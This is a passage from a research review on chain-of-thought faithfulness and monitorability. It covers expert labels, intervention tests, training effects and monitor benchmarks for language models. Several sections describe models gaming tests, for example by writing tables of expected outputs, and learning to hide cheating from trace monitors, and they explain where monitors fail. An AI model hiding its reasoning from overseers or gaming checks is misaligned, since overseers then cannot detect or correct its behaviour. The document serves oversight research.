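Shen and colleagues had two experts label reasoning traces from four models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. The experts labelled each trace separately, discussed the cases on which they disagreed or felt unsure, and discarded those they could not settle. Their final agreement was high, with $\kappa$ between 0.81 and 0.97, though discussing and discarding cases would have raised it.

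They then compared the labels with the results of existing measures. Five of these alter the trace or the answer options and check whether the answer changes. Across the four models and four subjects, these five gave 80 values of $\kappa$, from −0.20 to 0.54. More than a quarter were negative, and only three exceeded 0.41. Inserting mistakes had the highest average, about 0.20, while truncation averaged about 0.06. Two methods based on token probabilities scored between −0.20 and 0.09. Random guessing scored between −0.21 and 0.07 on these small samples, so many of the measures' results are indistinguishable from guessing.

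A language model that judged the whole trace did much better, with $\kappa$ between 0.30 and 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions. But its instructions defined unfaithfulness in the same terms as the experts' guidelines, so its success shows that a model can apply those guidelines, but not that it can determine how the answer was produced.

The experts could not observe that either, so they looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps, unexplained reversals, or a one-sided case for the chosen option. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. In the trace, the model says that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and correctly concludes that it did not stand for anything. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion seems to follow from that reasoning. The coat calculation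 that left out the professor's influence contains none of these signs, so the experts would probably have labelled it faithful.

This is the kind of judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg advised against, and it changes what the low agreement means. A test that inserts mistakes could measure dependence accurately and still disagree with labels that measure how coherent a trace is. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the visible signs match the model's actual decision process. The results do show that trace interventions and expert reading can't replace each other.

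### Training on one measure and scoring on the rest

If several measures track the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a method called FaithMATE. They sampled several traces for each question and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on the other measures. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and questions on elementary science (OpenBookQA) and logic (LogiQA).

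Four of the measures change the trace through truncation, inserted mistakes, filler or paraphrase. Training on one of these raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and in 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the measures were unrelated, scores would rise in about 36 of the 72 comparisons on each dataset. The comparisons are not independent, because they share models and training runs, but the tendency towards improvement is fairly clear.

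The link with unlearning, which changes the model's weights instead of the text, was stronger. Training on a trace intervention raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases, and training on unlearning raised the intervention scores in 47 of 55. On OpenBookQA, training on filler raised the unlearning score 83% as much as training on unlearning did. However, training on unlearning raised that score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

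Part of the shared improvement may be unrelated to faithfulness. The intervention scores measure how far the probability of the model's original answer falls, and it cannot fall by more than its starting value. Training that made the models more confident could therefore have raised several scores at once. Accuracy on OpenBookQA did rise in every configuration. This explanation fits unlearning less well, because unlearning counts changed answers and a more confident model should change its answer less often.

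The measures also conflicted. When Sun and colleagues trained on inserted mistakes, the paraphrase score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. By itself this is weak evidence, since 12 coin tosses give at least eight heads about 19% of the time. They also combined pairs of trained Llama models by adding their weight changes. In all six combinations, the scores for truncation, mistakes and filler rose above those of the original model, while the paraphrase score moved further from its ideal value of zero. Their explanation is that a good paraphrase should not change the answer, while the other interventions should. A model that responds more strongly to any change in its trace would therefore improve on three measures and get worse on the fourth.

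Sun and colleagues left cue tests out of FaithMATE because the results of those tests depend heavily on the classifier. FaithMATE therefore does not test whether a model that relies more on its trace also mentions more of what influenced its answers.

### Cases where the process is known

Comparing measures with one another can't show which of them is right. For that, researchers need cases in which they know how the model reached its answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) creates such cases by editing models. The score it uses, called diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which a measure ranks a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. For a measure $\mathcal{F}$, a faithful explanation $u$ and an unfaithful one $v$,

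$$D(\mathcal{F}) = P\bigl(\mathcal{F}(u) > \mathcal{F}(v)\bigr).$$

A measure that ranked pairs at random would score 0.5. Suppose a model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that cites her singing is faithful, while one that cites the number of albums she has sold is not. If an experimenter edited the model to store that she is a painter, and the model based its answer on that, the explanation about singing would be unfaithful even though it is true. A measure that gives higher scores to correct statements would then score the unfaithful explanation higher. The method relies on the edit working as intended. If the model still used some trace of the old fact, the experimenter's labels would be wrong.

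*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains small transformers from scratch on a synthetic task, related to modular arithmetic, that needs one known step between problem and solution. It adds different amounts of noise to the prompts and to the reasoning in the training data. It then measures whether the steps the model writes are consistent with one another, and whether changing the reasoning changes the solution.

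The models did well on both measures when the reasoning contained little noise, but got sharply worse on both once the noise passed a critical level. Their written steps became less consistent, and altering those steps barely affected the solution, which suggests that the models had begun to skip the reasoning step. Two quite different measures thus detected the same change. But the task has only one step and one obvious shortcut, whereas a large model can recall an answer, follow a hint, repair an error or combine several of these.

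### Why the findings conflict

Wang and colleagues list contradictory findings on how task difficulty, trace length and model size affect faithfulness. Some of the contradictions arise because the studies measured different things.

The measures seem to disagree most clearly about task difficulty. According to the survey, Chen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues found more unfaithfulness on harder problems. Shen and colleagues' experts likewise judged 18% of traces unfaithful on easy logic questions and 38% on hard ones. Lanham and colleagues' truncation test suggests the opposite, since answers depended far more on the trace in algebra than in easy school science. These findings are compatible because, on a hard question, a model may need its trace to make progress and may also be more likely to skip a step or use a hint without saying so.

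The findings on trace length hardly conflict. According to the survey, Chua and Evans suggest that penalising length in training may make traces less faithful, while Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tend to be longer. These are compatible because Chua and Evans's suggestion concerns the effect of training a model to write less, whereas Chen and colleagues compared traces a model had already written. Suppose a model writes 200 words on easy questions and admits using a cue 60% of the time, but writes 600 words on hard ones and admits it 30% of the time. Its longer traces are less faithful, but a length penalty could still make both kinds of trace less faithful by causing the model to drop some admissions from each.

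The conflict over model size is harder to explain. In tests by Lanham and colleagues and by Bentham and colleagues, models beyond a certain size depended less on their traces, perhaps because they could answer more questions without them. The two stronger models did better overall on Shen and colleagues' labels, but those labels depend on how well the trace reads, so the two kinds of study may have measured different things. However, Bao and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also tested causal links between the trace and the answer, and the survey cites both as finding larger models more faithful. Differences in models and tasks must therefore explain part of the conflict.

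Results can also depend on the language of the questions. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters the same exam questions in eight languages, from English to Yoruba. On questions that need knowledge, such as those on world religions, replacing one word of the trace with its opposite changed the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models depended more on their traces in languages with less available text. On questions that need calculation or logic, this intervention showed no such trend.

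Their explanation is that a model has less knowledge to draw on in Yoruba, so it can't fall back on a memorized answer when the trace goes wrong. A calculation has to be worked out in any language. Falling back on memorized answers may also lower the scores of large models, which store more knowledge and so depend less on the trace.

These results warrant some caution because the models produced a usable trace and answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, and the usable responses may be unusual. The difference between knowledge and reasoning questions had the same direction in every check of the inserted-mistake test, but was no longer statistically significant in three of the stricter checks. Most of the variation in available text also comes from two languages, Swahili and Yoruba.

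In languages other than English, cue tests give different results from tests of how much models rely on their traces. Resck and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues, who found that models relied more on their traces outside English, and Onyame and colleagues, who found that traces in various languages almost never mentioned misleading hints. A monitor looking for hidden influences would learn little from such traces, even if the answers depended heavily on them.

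Studies can score the same behaviour in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues count it against a model if a paraphrase changes its answer, because the meaning should be the same. Resck and colleagues found that their paraphrases changed the answer twice as often as their inserted mistakes did, so they treat paraphrasing as a way of corrupting the trace and count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness. Both choices make sense within their own study, but the two sets of paraphrase scores can't be compared directly.

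### One property or several

Suppose that there is a single property $F$ and that two measures record it with independent random errors, $m_1 = F + e_1$ and $m_2 = F + e_2$. Let $r_i = \text{Var}(F)/\text{Var}(m_i)$ be the share of each measure's variation that comes from $F$. The correlation between the measures is then

$$\text{corr}(m_1, m_2) = \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

If two measures track the same property but half the variation in each is error, their correlation is only 0.5. Low agreement is therefore not enough to show that they track different properties. Averaging nine independent runs of each measure, if a researcher could do so, would raise the reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$ to 0.9, and the correlation would also rise to 0.9 if both measures tracked the same property. If they tracked different properties, the correlation would level off below 1, however many runs were averaged.

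The measures certainly contain a lot of error. Many agreed with expert labels no better than random guessing did, a faulty program for reading answers distorted one of Basu and Chakraborty's scores, and Jia and colleagues' two measures of necessity contradicted each other. The best evidence that the measures reflect a single underlying property comes from FaithMATE, where training on one measure usually improved results on others, and from the small transformers, where both measures changed at the same point.

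Random error does not explain all the disagreement. It would not produce 883 disagreements in one direction and two in the other, but a stricter standard on one scale would. It also would not make reasoning on hard questions look more faithful in tests of dependence and less faithful in cue tests. Those two kinds of test also measure different things, since a trace can determine the answer without mentioning what shaped the trace.

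The evidence fits a mixture of the two readings. Truncation, filler, inserted mistakes and unlearning probably all measure how much the answer depends on the content of the trace, though with considerable error. Whether the trace mentions an outside influence is a separate property, and so is how coherent readers find it. A claim that models are "more faithful" in Yoruba than in English therefore means only that more of their answers change in Yoruba when someone tampers with the trace. Those traces may or may not mention a professor's opinion that had changed the answer.

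## How training changes faithfulness

Standard training for reasoning models rewards only the final answer, so any effect on the faithfulness of the reasoning trace is a side effect. Wang and colleagues' survey concludes that this training improves faithfulness, but several papers from 2026 report harm. Either effect is possible because a model can earn the reward in more than one way.

### What a reward on the answer can change

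Take one question $x$ with correct answer $a^*$. The chance that the model earns the reward is

$$J = \sum_T p(T \mid x)\, p(a^* \mid x, T).$$

Training can raise this sum by making helpful traces more common, or by making the right answer more likely whatever the trace contains. Suppose a model writes a helpful trace half the time and a useless one the other half, and answers correctly 90% of the time after a helpful trace and 10% after a useless one. Its accuracy is 50%. If training makes 90% of the traces helpful, accuracy rises to 82%, and replacing a helpful trace with a useless one still lowers the chance of a correct answer by 80 percentage points. Accuracy could also reach 82% if training left the traces unchanged but taught the model to answer correctly 74% of the time after a useless one. The same replacement would then lower the chance of a correct answer by only 16 points. Jia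 and colleagues call this direct route from question to answer a shortcut.

A model is more likely to learn the shortcut if it can do the task without writing anything down. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, on 40 kinds of automatically marked puzzle. They measured two properties of the traces before and after RLVR. One is a version of the truncation test that uses probabilities. If a trace has $n$ tokens and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ of them, the causal importance of the reasoning is

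$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{JS}(p_k, p_n).$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 bit when one is 0 and the other is 1. If the answer's probability is 10% in the first half of the trace and 90% in the second, CIR is about 0.27 bits. The other measure, sufficiency (SR), uses a second model as a verifier. The answer is deleted from the trace, and the verifier answers once with the question and the trace and once with the trace alone. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match.

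CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues then trained the model again without reasoning traces. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version without traces was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where either measure had ended high, the version with traces was 18 points more accurate. In a geometry task, for example, the traces began to include line equations and the point where the lines met. In a task that involved rotating and cropping number grids, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans.

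CIR fell on about half the tasks, so this looks more like an inconsistent effect than general damage. The models were small and had not been trained to reason before answering, so a large reasoning model might behave differently. But the comparison with training without traces is good evidence that a rising score can come from the shortcut.

### Which test each side used

Wang and colleagues claim that RLVR models are more faithful, based on cue tests and reversed comparisons, but none of these tests shows whether the answer depends on the trace. The studies also compared finished models. DeepSeek-R1's training included both supervised examples and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't show which of them made its admission rates higher than DeepSeek-V3's.

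The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning reduces faithfulness is a fall of 10 to 14 points, which Basu and Chakraborty present as the effect of standard reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The figure comes from *RFEval*'s comparison of MiMo and Olmo models and applies only to reinforcement learning added after supervised training. In Basu and Chakraborty's own deletion test, models trained with reinforcement learning did better, but the models compared also differed in many other ways.

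Some of the other negative results use "faithful" in a different sense. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. It counts a response as faithful if its trace is correct and agrees with its answer, and finds that training for accuracy can lower the share of such responses. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), whose main setting is open-book question answering, finds that rewarding only the answer worsens "faithfulness hallucinations" in small reasoning models, even in traces that end in the right answer. Wang and colleagues cite a definition of faithfulness hallucinations as text that departs from the user's input or contradicts itself. Both results are about the quality of the steps, and a model can write bad steps whether or not it uses them to reach its answer.

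*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) comes closer to a fair test of the positive claim because it follows the same models through training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 800 steps on different mixtures of data. During training, they planted hints and had another model, the monitor, read the traces to detect the hints' influence. They scored the results by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared, so a perfect score is 1.

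The best score in the first 300 steps was 0.06 above the starting score with science data and 0.17 above it with instruction-following data, where the model is rewarded for obeying explicit constraints. Further training added at most 0.09, and with mathematics data the score fell by 0.04. Some of the early peak will be luck, so using the best early checkpoint overstates the early gain and understates later progress. Still, Xiong and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues for the same pattern, an early rise followed by a plateau or decline. The gains were also not universal, as training Qwen3-4B on science data made its traces considerably harder to monitor on code questions.

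Changes inside the models help to explain the conflict. Models with higher scores gave less varied responses and attended more to the prompt, but the trace did not have a stronger causal effect on their answers. Attention from the answer to the trace was often lower in these models. A model may therefore become more likely to mention a hint because it attends more to the prompt, without depending more on its own steps. Scores on cue tests would then improve, while trace interventions would show no improvement or even a decline.

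Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and variable link between accuracy and monitorability, and for some models and subjects the link was negative. The choice of training data seemed to matter more. Qwen3-4B's best monitorability score was 0.54 when it trained without instruction-following data. It reached 0.64 when it trained for 600 steps on the other data and then 600 on instruction following, though this version also had more training in total.

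### Learning from examples and preferences

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method of preference training. According to Wang and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found that both kinds of training can weaken faithfulness, and Lobo and colleagues found that fine-tuning affects the faithfulness of small models more than that of large ones.

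Bao and colleagues also describe faithful reasoning as a chain from question to trace to answer. A direct link from question to answer undermines that chain. Fine-tuning could strengthen the direct link if the examples give answers without the reasoning that leads to them. That would also explain why other studies, whose examples include the reasoning, find that supervised training helps.

Yu and colleagues chose eight of the tasks on which both of their measures were near zero after RLVR. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write out solutions as if teaching a student, then fine-tuned the model on these traces, without the final answers, before starting RLVR. Fine-tuning on as few as two examples changed the results.

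| Example traces before RLVR | CIR after RLVR | SR after RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. The fine-tuned model wrote out the grid after each operation, whereas before it had restated the task. It seems that RLVR can strengthen a good way of reasoning that the model already has, but often doesn't produce one by itself.

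In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They study RLVR when there are very few training problems, when many of the answer keys are wrong, or when the reward comes from the model's own outputs. They define faithfulness as how well the steps logically support the answer, which is closer to what other researchers call validity.

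One study measures how long the training reward keeps rising. Trained on only eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum reward, and by then had gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a separate set of problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Llama had memorised the training answers, and the steps in its traces often did not justify them. Its training reward hardly changed even when up to 90% of the answer keys were wrong, which suggests that it memorised the wrong answers too. Its outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of exploration was not the problem.

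Rahman and colleagues conclude that faithfulness before reinforcement learning predicts whether a model will learn something general. Comparing two model families can't establish this on its own, because Qwen's mathematical model had also seen far more mathematics. They therefore fine-tuned versions of Llama on the same prompts, with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Only the versions trained on traces had better-supported answers and went on to generalise under all three kinds of weak supervision. Extra pre-training on mathematics increased the benefit but could not replace the traces. This is good evidence that training on examples with reasoning makes the steps more valid, but weaker evidence about whether the model uses those steps. Still, memorised answers attached to irrelevant steps are what one would expect from a model that had learned a shortcut to the answer.

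### Making the answer depend on the trace

The most direct way to prevent the shortcut is to have a separate program do the final calculation instead of the language model. In Faithful CoT, which Wang and colleagues describe, the model translates the question into smaller questions and symbolic steps, and a program such as a Python interpreter executes them. In Logic-LM, the model translates the question into a logical formulation for an external reasoner and revises the translation if the reasoner returns an error. Neither system needs a reward for faithfulness. The solver's answer follows from the code by design, so that link needs no testing. Wang and colleagues give no faithfulness scores for either system.

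The guarantee doesn't cover the translation. In the coat example, a model swayed by a professor who favours D might enter the price rise as 22.5% instead of 20%. The solver would then correctly report a final price 2% below the original. A reader could see the wrong number in the code but couldn't tell from the code why it was there. These systems can also fail on a syntax error, and they only work on questions that a solver can handle. The later systems SymbCoT and FLARE have the language model carry out the symbolic steps itself instead of using an external solver, but this gives up the guarantee.

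Viteri and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. According to Wang and colleagues, this method rewards traces that lead to the correct answer even when the original prompt is removed. Jia and colleagues call this property sufficiency. With this training, traces should contain more of the information needed for the answer. An obvious way to exploit this reward is to write the answer in the trace or copy the question into it.

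Yu and colleagues guard against both in a closely related method that adds SR or CIR to the usual reward for a correct answer. SR already excludes any explicit statement of the answer, and a stricter version also removes paraphrases of the question. Rewarding either measure generally improved the other and left accuracy about the same, and the gains held under the stricter version. On tasks that the model almost always failed at first, the added reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

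*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can choose to abstain from acting, reports less success. It added a reward based on how much the model's behaviour changed when the trace was altered, but this brought no measurable improvement over rewarding accuracy alone. Much of the effect of altering a trace came from disturbing its format, so a model could earn the reward by relying on the presence of a reasoning passage, whatever the passage said. Yu and colleagues' CIR is open to the same objection, because truncation also disturbs the format, but the rise in SR suggests that their traces did gain content. *Why2Speak* also found that results varied more between three random seeds of the same training than between different rewards, which is a reason for caution about any comparison that uses only one training run per method.

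FRODO (Paul and colleagues, 2024) uses preference training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the model first learns by DPO to prefer correct reasoning paths to counterfactual or irrelevant ones. It then learns to connect correct answers with correct paths and incorrect answers with incorrect paths. A further penalty discourages confidence in incorrect reasoning. Paul and colleagues tested the method by comparing the model's performance with and without its reasoning. Learning to connect incorrect answers with incorrect paths matters most for faithfulness, since a model that always corrected mistakes in its reasoning could give the right answer without using that reasoning. It may also make the model easier to mislead, because the model learns to follow incorrect reasoning instead of correcting it.

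Jia and colleagues keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. During the update, one method stops the answer from attending to the prompt, and another allows that attention but blocks gradients through it. A third lets only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the update, and a fourth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. They tested these methods on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time, and on code repair, where a model could pass the visible tests by writing a table of the expected outputs while its trace described searching for the bug. They report that these shortcuts became more visible in the traces, and that in some settings models also followed wrong hints less often. Their main faithfulness scores measure gradients, which some of the methods manipulate directly, so the changes in behaviour are better evidence.

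Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model whenever deleting a step of its reasoning changes its answer. They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 problems, and the average reward was −0.13 for their method and −0.34 for ordinary training. This comparison does not show that individual steps became more necessary.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace for helping another model, the simulator, to predict what the first model will do on a related question. Let $x'$ be the related question and $A'$ the model's answer to it. The simulator $g$ reads the original question, trace and answer, and the trace passes if

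$$g(x, T, A, x') = A'.$$

Suppose a professor favours D in the coat question and the model answers D, but it would answer B if the question didn't mention the professor. If the model writes "my own sum gives B, but I'll follow the professor" in its trace, the simulator can predict B for the question without the professor. If the model instead writes a tidy but false calculation ending in D, the simulator wrongly predicts D, and the trace fails. Crediting the professor when he didn't affect the answer can also mislead the simulator, so the model can't succeed by crediting him every time.

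When a trace fails, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the influence openly and passes. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. Hase and Potts report that rewriting is five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone.

For planted cues, their measure is

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}},$$

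where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A model whose traces always credited the professor would have a specificity of 0 and so a G-mean of 0. The method raised this score by about 35 points in experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters, and did better than prompts that explained the test to the model or asked for more reasoning. The larger models were no more faithful at the start but gained more from the training.

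The simulator's accuracy rose much less, by only about 2 points, when a language model wrote the related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. Hase and Potts trained the model only on cues that argue for an option, and they also tested it on six such cues it had not seen. The improvement did not carry over to cues that argue against an option. The model may therefore have learned to report a familiar kind of cue more than to describe its reasoning in general. The method rewards only an accurate account of what the model did, so the model can still defer to the professor as often as before.

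### Penalising what the trace contains

Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model during training when its traces contain plans to cheat can teach it to hide its misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Xiong and colleagues cite that paper as one of several that found rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can make its traces less useful for monitoring.

In an invented example, a model repairing code earns 1 point when the tests pass. Its honest repairs pass 30% of the time, so they earn 0.3 on average, while cheating always passes. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever a monitor finds cheating in the trace, cheating openly earns 0.2, which is less than honest work, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The flagged traces may therefore disappear while silent cheating remains the most rewarded behaviour. The developer would have to inspect the code to find out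 whether the model has stopped cheating.

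## Whether an observer can use the trace

In the coat example, a trace that mentions following the professor leaves out nearly everything the model computed, but a reader can still learn from it what influenced the answer. People who watch models for misbehaviour mostly need traces to be informative in this limited sense. They use the term monitorability for how well an observer, or monitor, can detect specified properties of a model's behaviour from its trace.

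*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) presents monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that a trace cannot and should not reflect every detail of a computation, so a monitor only needs to tell whether a given factor was among the key ones behind the answer. An experimenter can often design a test where this is known in advance, then check whether the monitor gets it right. The test doesn't require corrupting the trace, so a model isn't penalized for repairing a damaged step.

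However, each score applies to only one monitor and one property. A trace that reveals a professor's influence may reveal nothing about a plan to cheat, and a strong monitor may be able to interpret a trace that a weak one can't.

### Why hard tasks might need written reasoning

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect traces to be informative. The first is necessity, since a Transformer needs the trace as working memory on long problems. The second is propensity, a model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't need to. They consider propensity less reliable, because training or the model's awareness of being monitored could override it.

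The safety argument rests mainly on necessity, but it also needs several assumptions. One is that serious harms require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this likely for harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they call it an open question, particularly as people trust models with tasks where one careless action could do damage. Another assumption is that the text stays readable. Models learn human language from their early training data, but reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to preserve it. The argument also assumes that the model cannot reason anywhere else. Researchers have built models that carry out many steps in internal states without writing anything, and such models could lose the safety advantage altogether.

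Even if all of this holds, the reasoning a model has to write down may not include what a monitor needs. A model might have to write out the coat calculation to reach any answer, without having to write that it changed a figure to please the professor. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this gap. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* claims to be the first work to demonstrate such failures in cases where the model needed its trace to reach the answer.

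Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) takes a more optimistic view. It accepts that traces are frequently unfaithful but says that this tends to happen on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the trace, and predicts that traces will be informative on hard ones. The two positions are compatible if a trace the model needs is more informative on average but isn't guaranteed to contain any particular fact. Standard cue tests can't settle this because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, existing faithfulness tests don't separate necessity from propensity and typically use simple question answering.

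### The tests and the score

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) measures the monitor's success directly. OpenAI uses the paper's tests, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three types. In each, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did.

- An intervention test changes something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and asks whether the change influenced the answer.
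- A process test uses a problem with few valid routes to a solution, such as a proof that needs certain theorems, and asks which steps the model took.
- An outcome-property test asks about a feature of the output that the experimenter can check independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score is the one that Xiong and colleagues used to follow models through training:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

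The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other cases that it clears. The score is the product of the two. A monitor that flags a share $q$ of cases at random scores $q(1-q)$, which is at most 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing. Some papers report the square root of the product instead, so 0.64 in one paper and 0.8 in another can describe the same performance. For process tests, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports only the TPR.

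*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) calls an outcome intervention-caused if it occurs with the hint but would not have occurred without it. Experimenters cannot observe the same run both ways, so in both intervention tests and cue tests they have to compare many runs with the hint and many without.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer applies Guan and colleagues' public tests, describes how to do this with 30 responses under each condition. A hint that has no effect will seem to work on some questions by chance. If the developer used the same responses to select those questions and to score the monitor, the monitor would be penalized for missing an influence that never existed. The report therefore uses some of the responses to select questions and others to calculate the score. It also drops a question if the second set shows no positive effect, which probably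 reintroduces a little selection bias.

Another benchmark, MonitorBench, handles the problem differently. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses its score:

$$\text{score} = \min\!\left(\frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{hint, target answer})}{R},\ 1\right).$$

$R$ is the smallest share of the target answers that the hint must have caused. Suppose a model gives the target answer in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 with one. The hint must have caused at least 60 of those 80 answers, so $R$ is 0.75. A monitor that flags 60% of the 80 runs scores $0.6/0.75 = 0.8$. Dividing by $R$ here is the same correction as dividing by $\alpha$ to adjust a cue test for chance switches. But a monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score on this measure and zero on g-mean², so scores on the two benchmarks can't be compared.

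In both kinds of test, the experimenter asks the monitor about one property, so a high score doesn't show that the monitor would detect an influence that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Measures that look at the trace itself

Meek and colleagues (2025) focus on the trace, as the title *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* indicates. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite them for tests that alter the trace, and describe trends in verbosity as showing whether a trace includes all the factors that caused an answer. Faithfulness and verbosity complement each other. A trace that reads "The professor says D, so D" passes a cue test because it mentions the cue, but it doesn't show an observer how the model handled the percentages. A long trace that covers every percentage but omits the professor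 fails the cue test despite its detail.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures that take less work to apply, legibility and coverage. Any capable language model can score them from a prompt, which makes it easy to track whether traces are becoming harder to read or leaving more out. But Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to coverage, because a judge that reads only the text can spot a missing step in the argument but can't detect an influence that the text omits.

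### What the trace adds to the actions

A monitor can also learn a lot from a model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. Guan and colleagues therefore compare three monitors. One is given only the trace and the task, one is given only the actions and outputs, and one is given everything. The difference the trace makes is often called uplift.

Here is an invented example. A model writes 200 programs, of which 100 cheat their tests and 100 are honest.

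| What the monitor sees | Cheats caught | Honest programs cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.45 |
| Trace only | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.72 |
| Both | 85 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 0.78 |

Adding the trace to the actions raises the score by 0.33. Suppose a newer model cheats more clumsily, so that the monitor catches 75 cheats from the actions alone. The actions-only score rises to 0.675, and if the other two scores stay the same, the uplift falls to 0.11 even though the traces are as informative as before. Davies and Bearman note that uplift can shrink either because traces have become poor or because action monitoring has improved. Readers can tell which has happened only if developers publish all three scores.

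A monitor with a good score may still raise many false alarms in practice. If only 1 run in 1,000 is a cheat, then in 100,000 runs the trace-only monitor would catch 80 of the 100 cheats but also flag 9,990 honest runs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Korbak and colleagues make the related point that developers can't judge from accuracy alone whether a monitor will prevent harm. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the model can easily try again.

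According to OpenAI, Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read the trace do substantially better than monitors that see only actions, and that models are generally easier to monitor when they write longer traces. Chen and colleagues found that traces that omit a cue tend to be longer. The two findings about length are compatible because OpenAI compared the same model at different settings of reasoning effort, which change how much it writes.

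### What developers report about their 2026 models

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to publish such results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing when it is released. They also suggested that developers use the results in decisions, such as going back to an earlier version of a model if its traces become harder to monitor during training.

The clearest report of a decline so far is OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, which describes "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models." On average over Guan and colleagues' tests, a monitor that read only the trace and one that saw everything both did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most trace lengths. A monitor that saw only the actions did better with Astra.

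Most of the drop comes from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared traces of the same length, the gap narrowed as the traces grew longer. When it compared the two models at medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower in almost every test. Comparing by length is better for finding the cause of the drop, but comparing by effort is closer to the conditions a monitor would face in practice, because whoever runs a model sets its reasoning effort, not the length of its traces.

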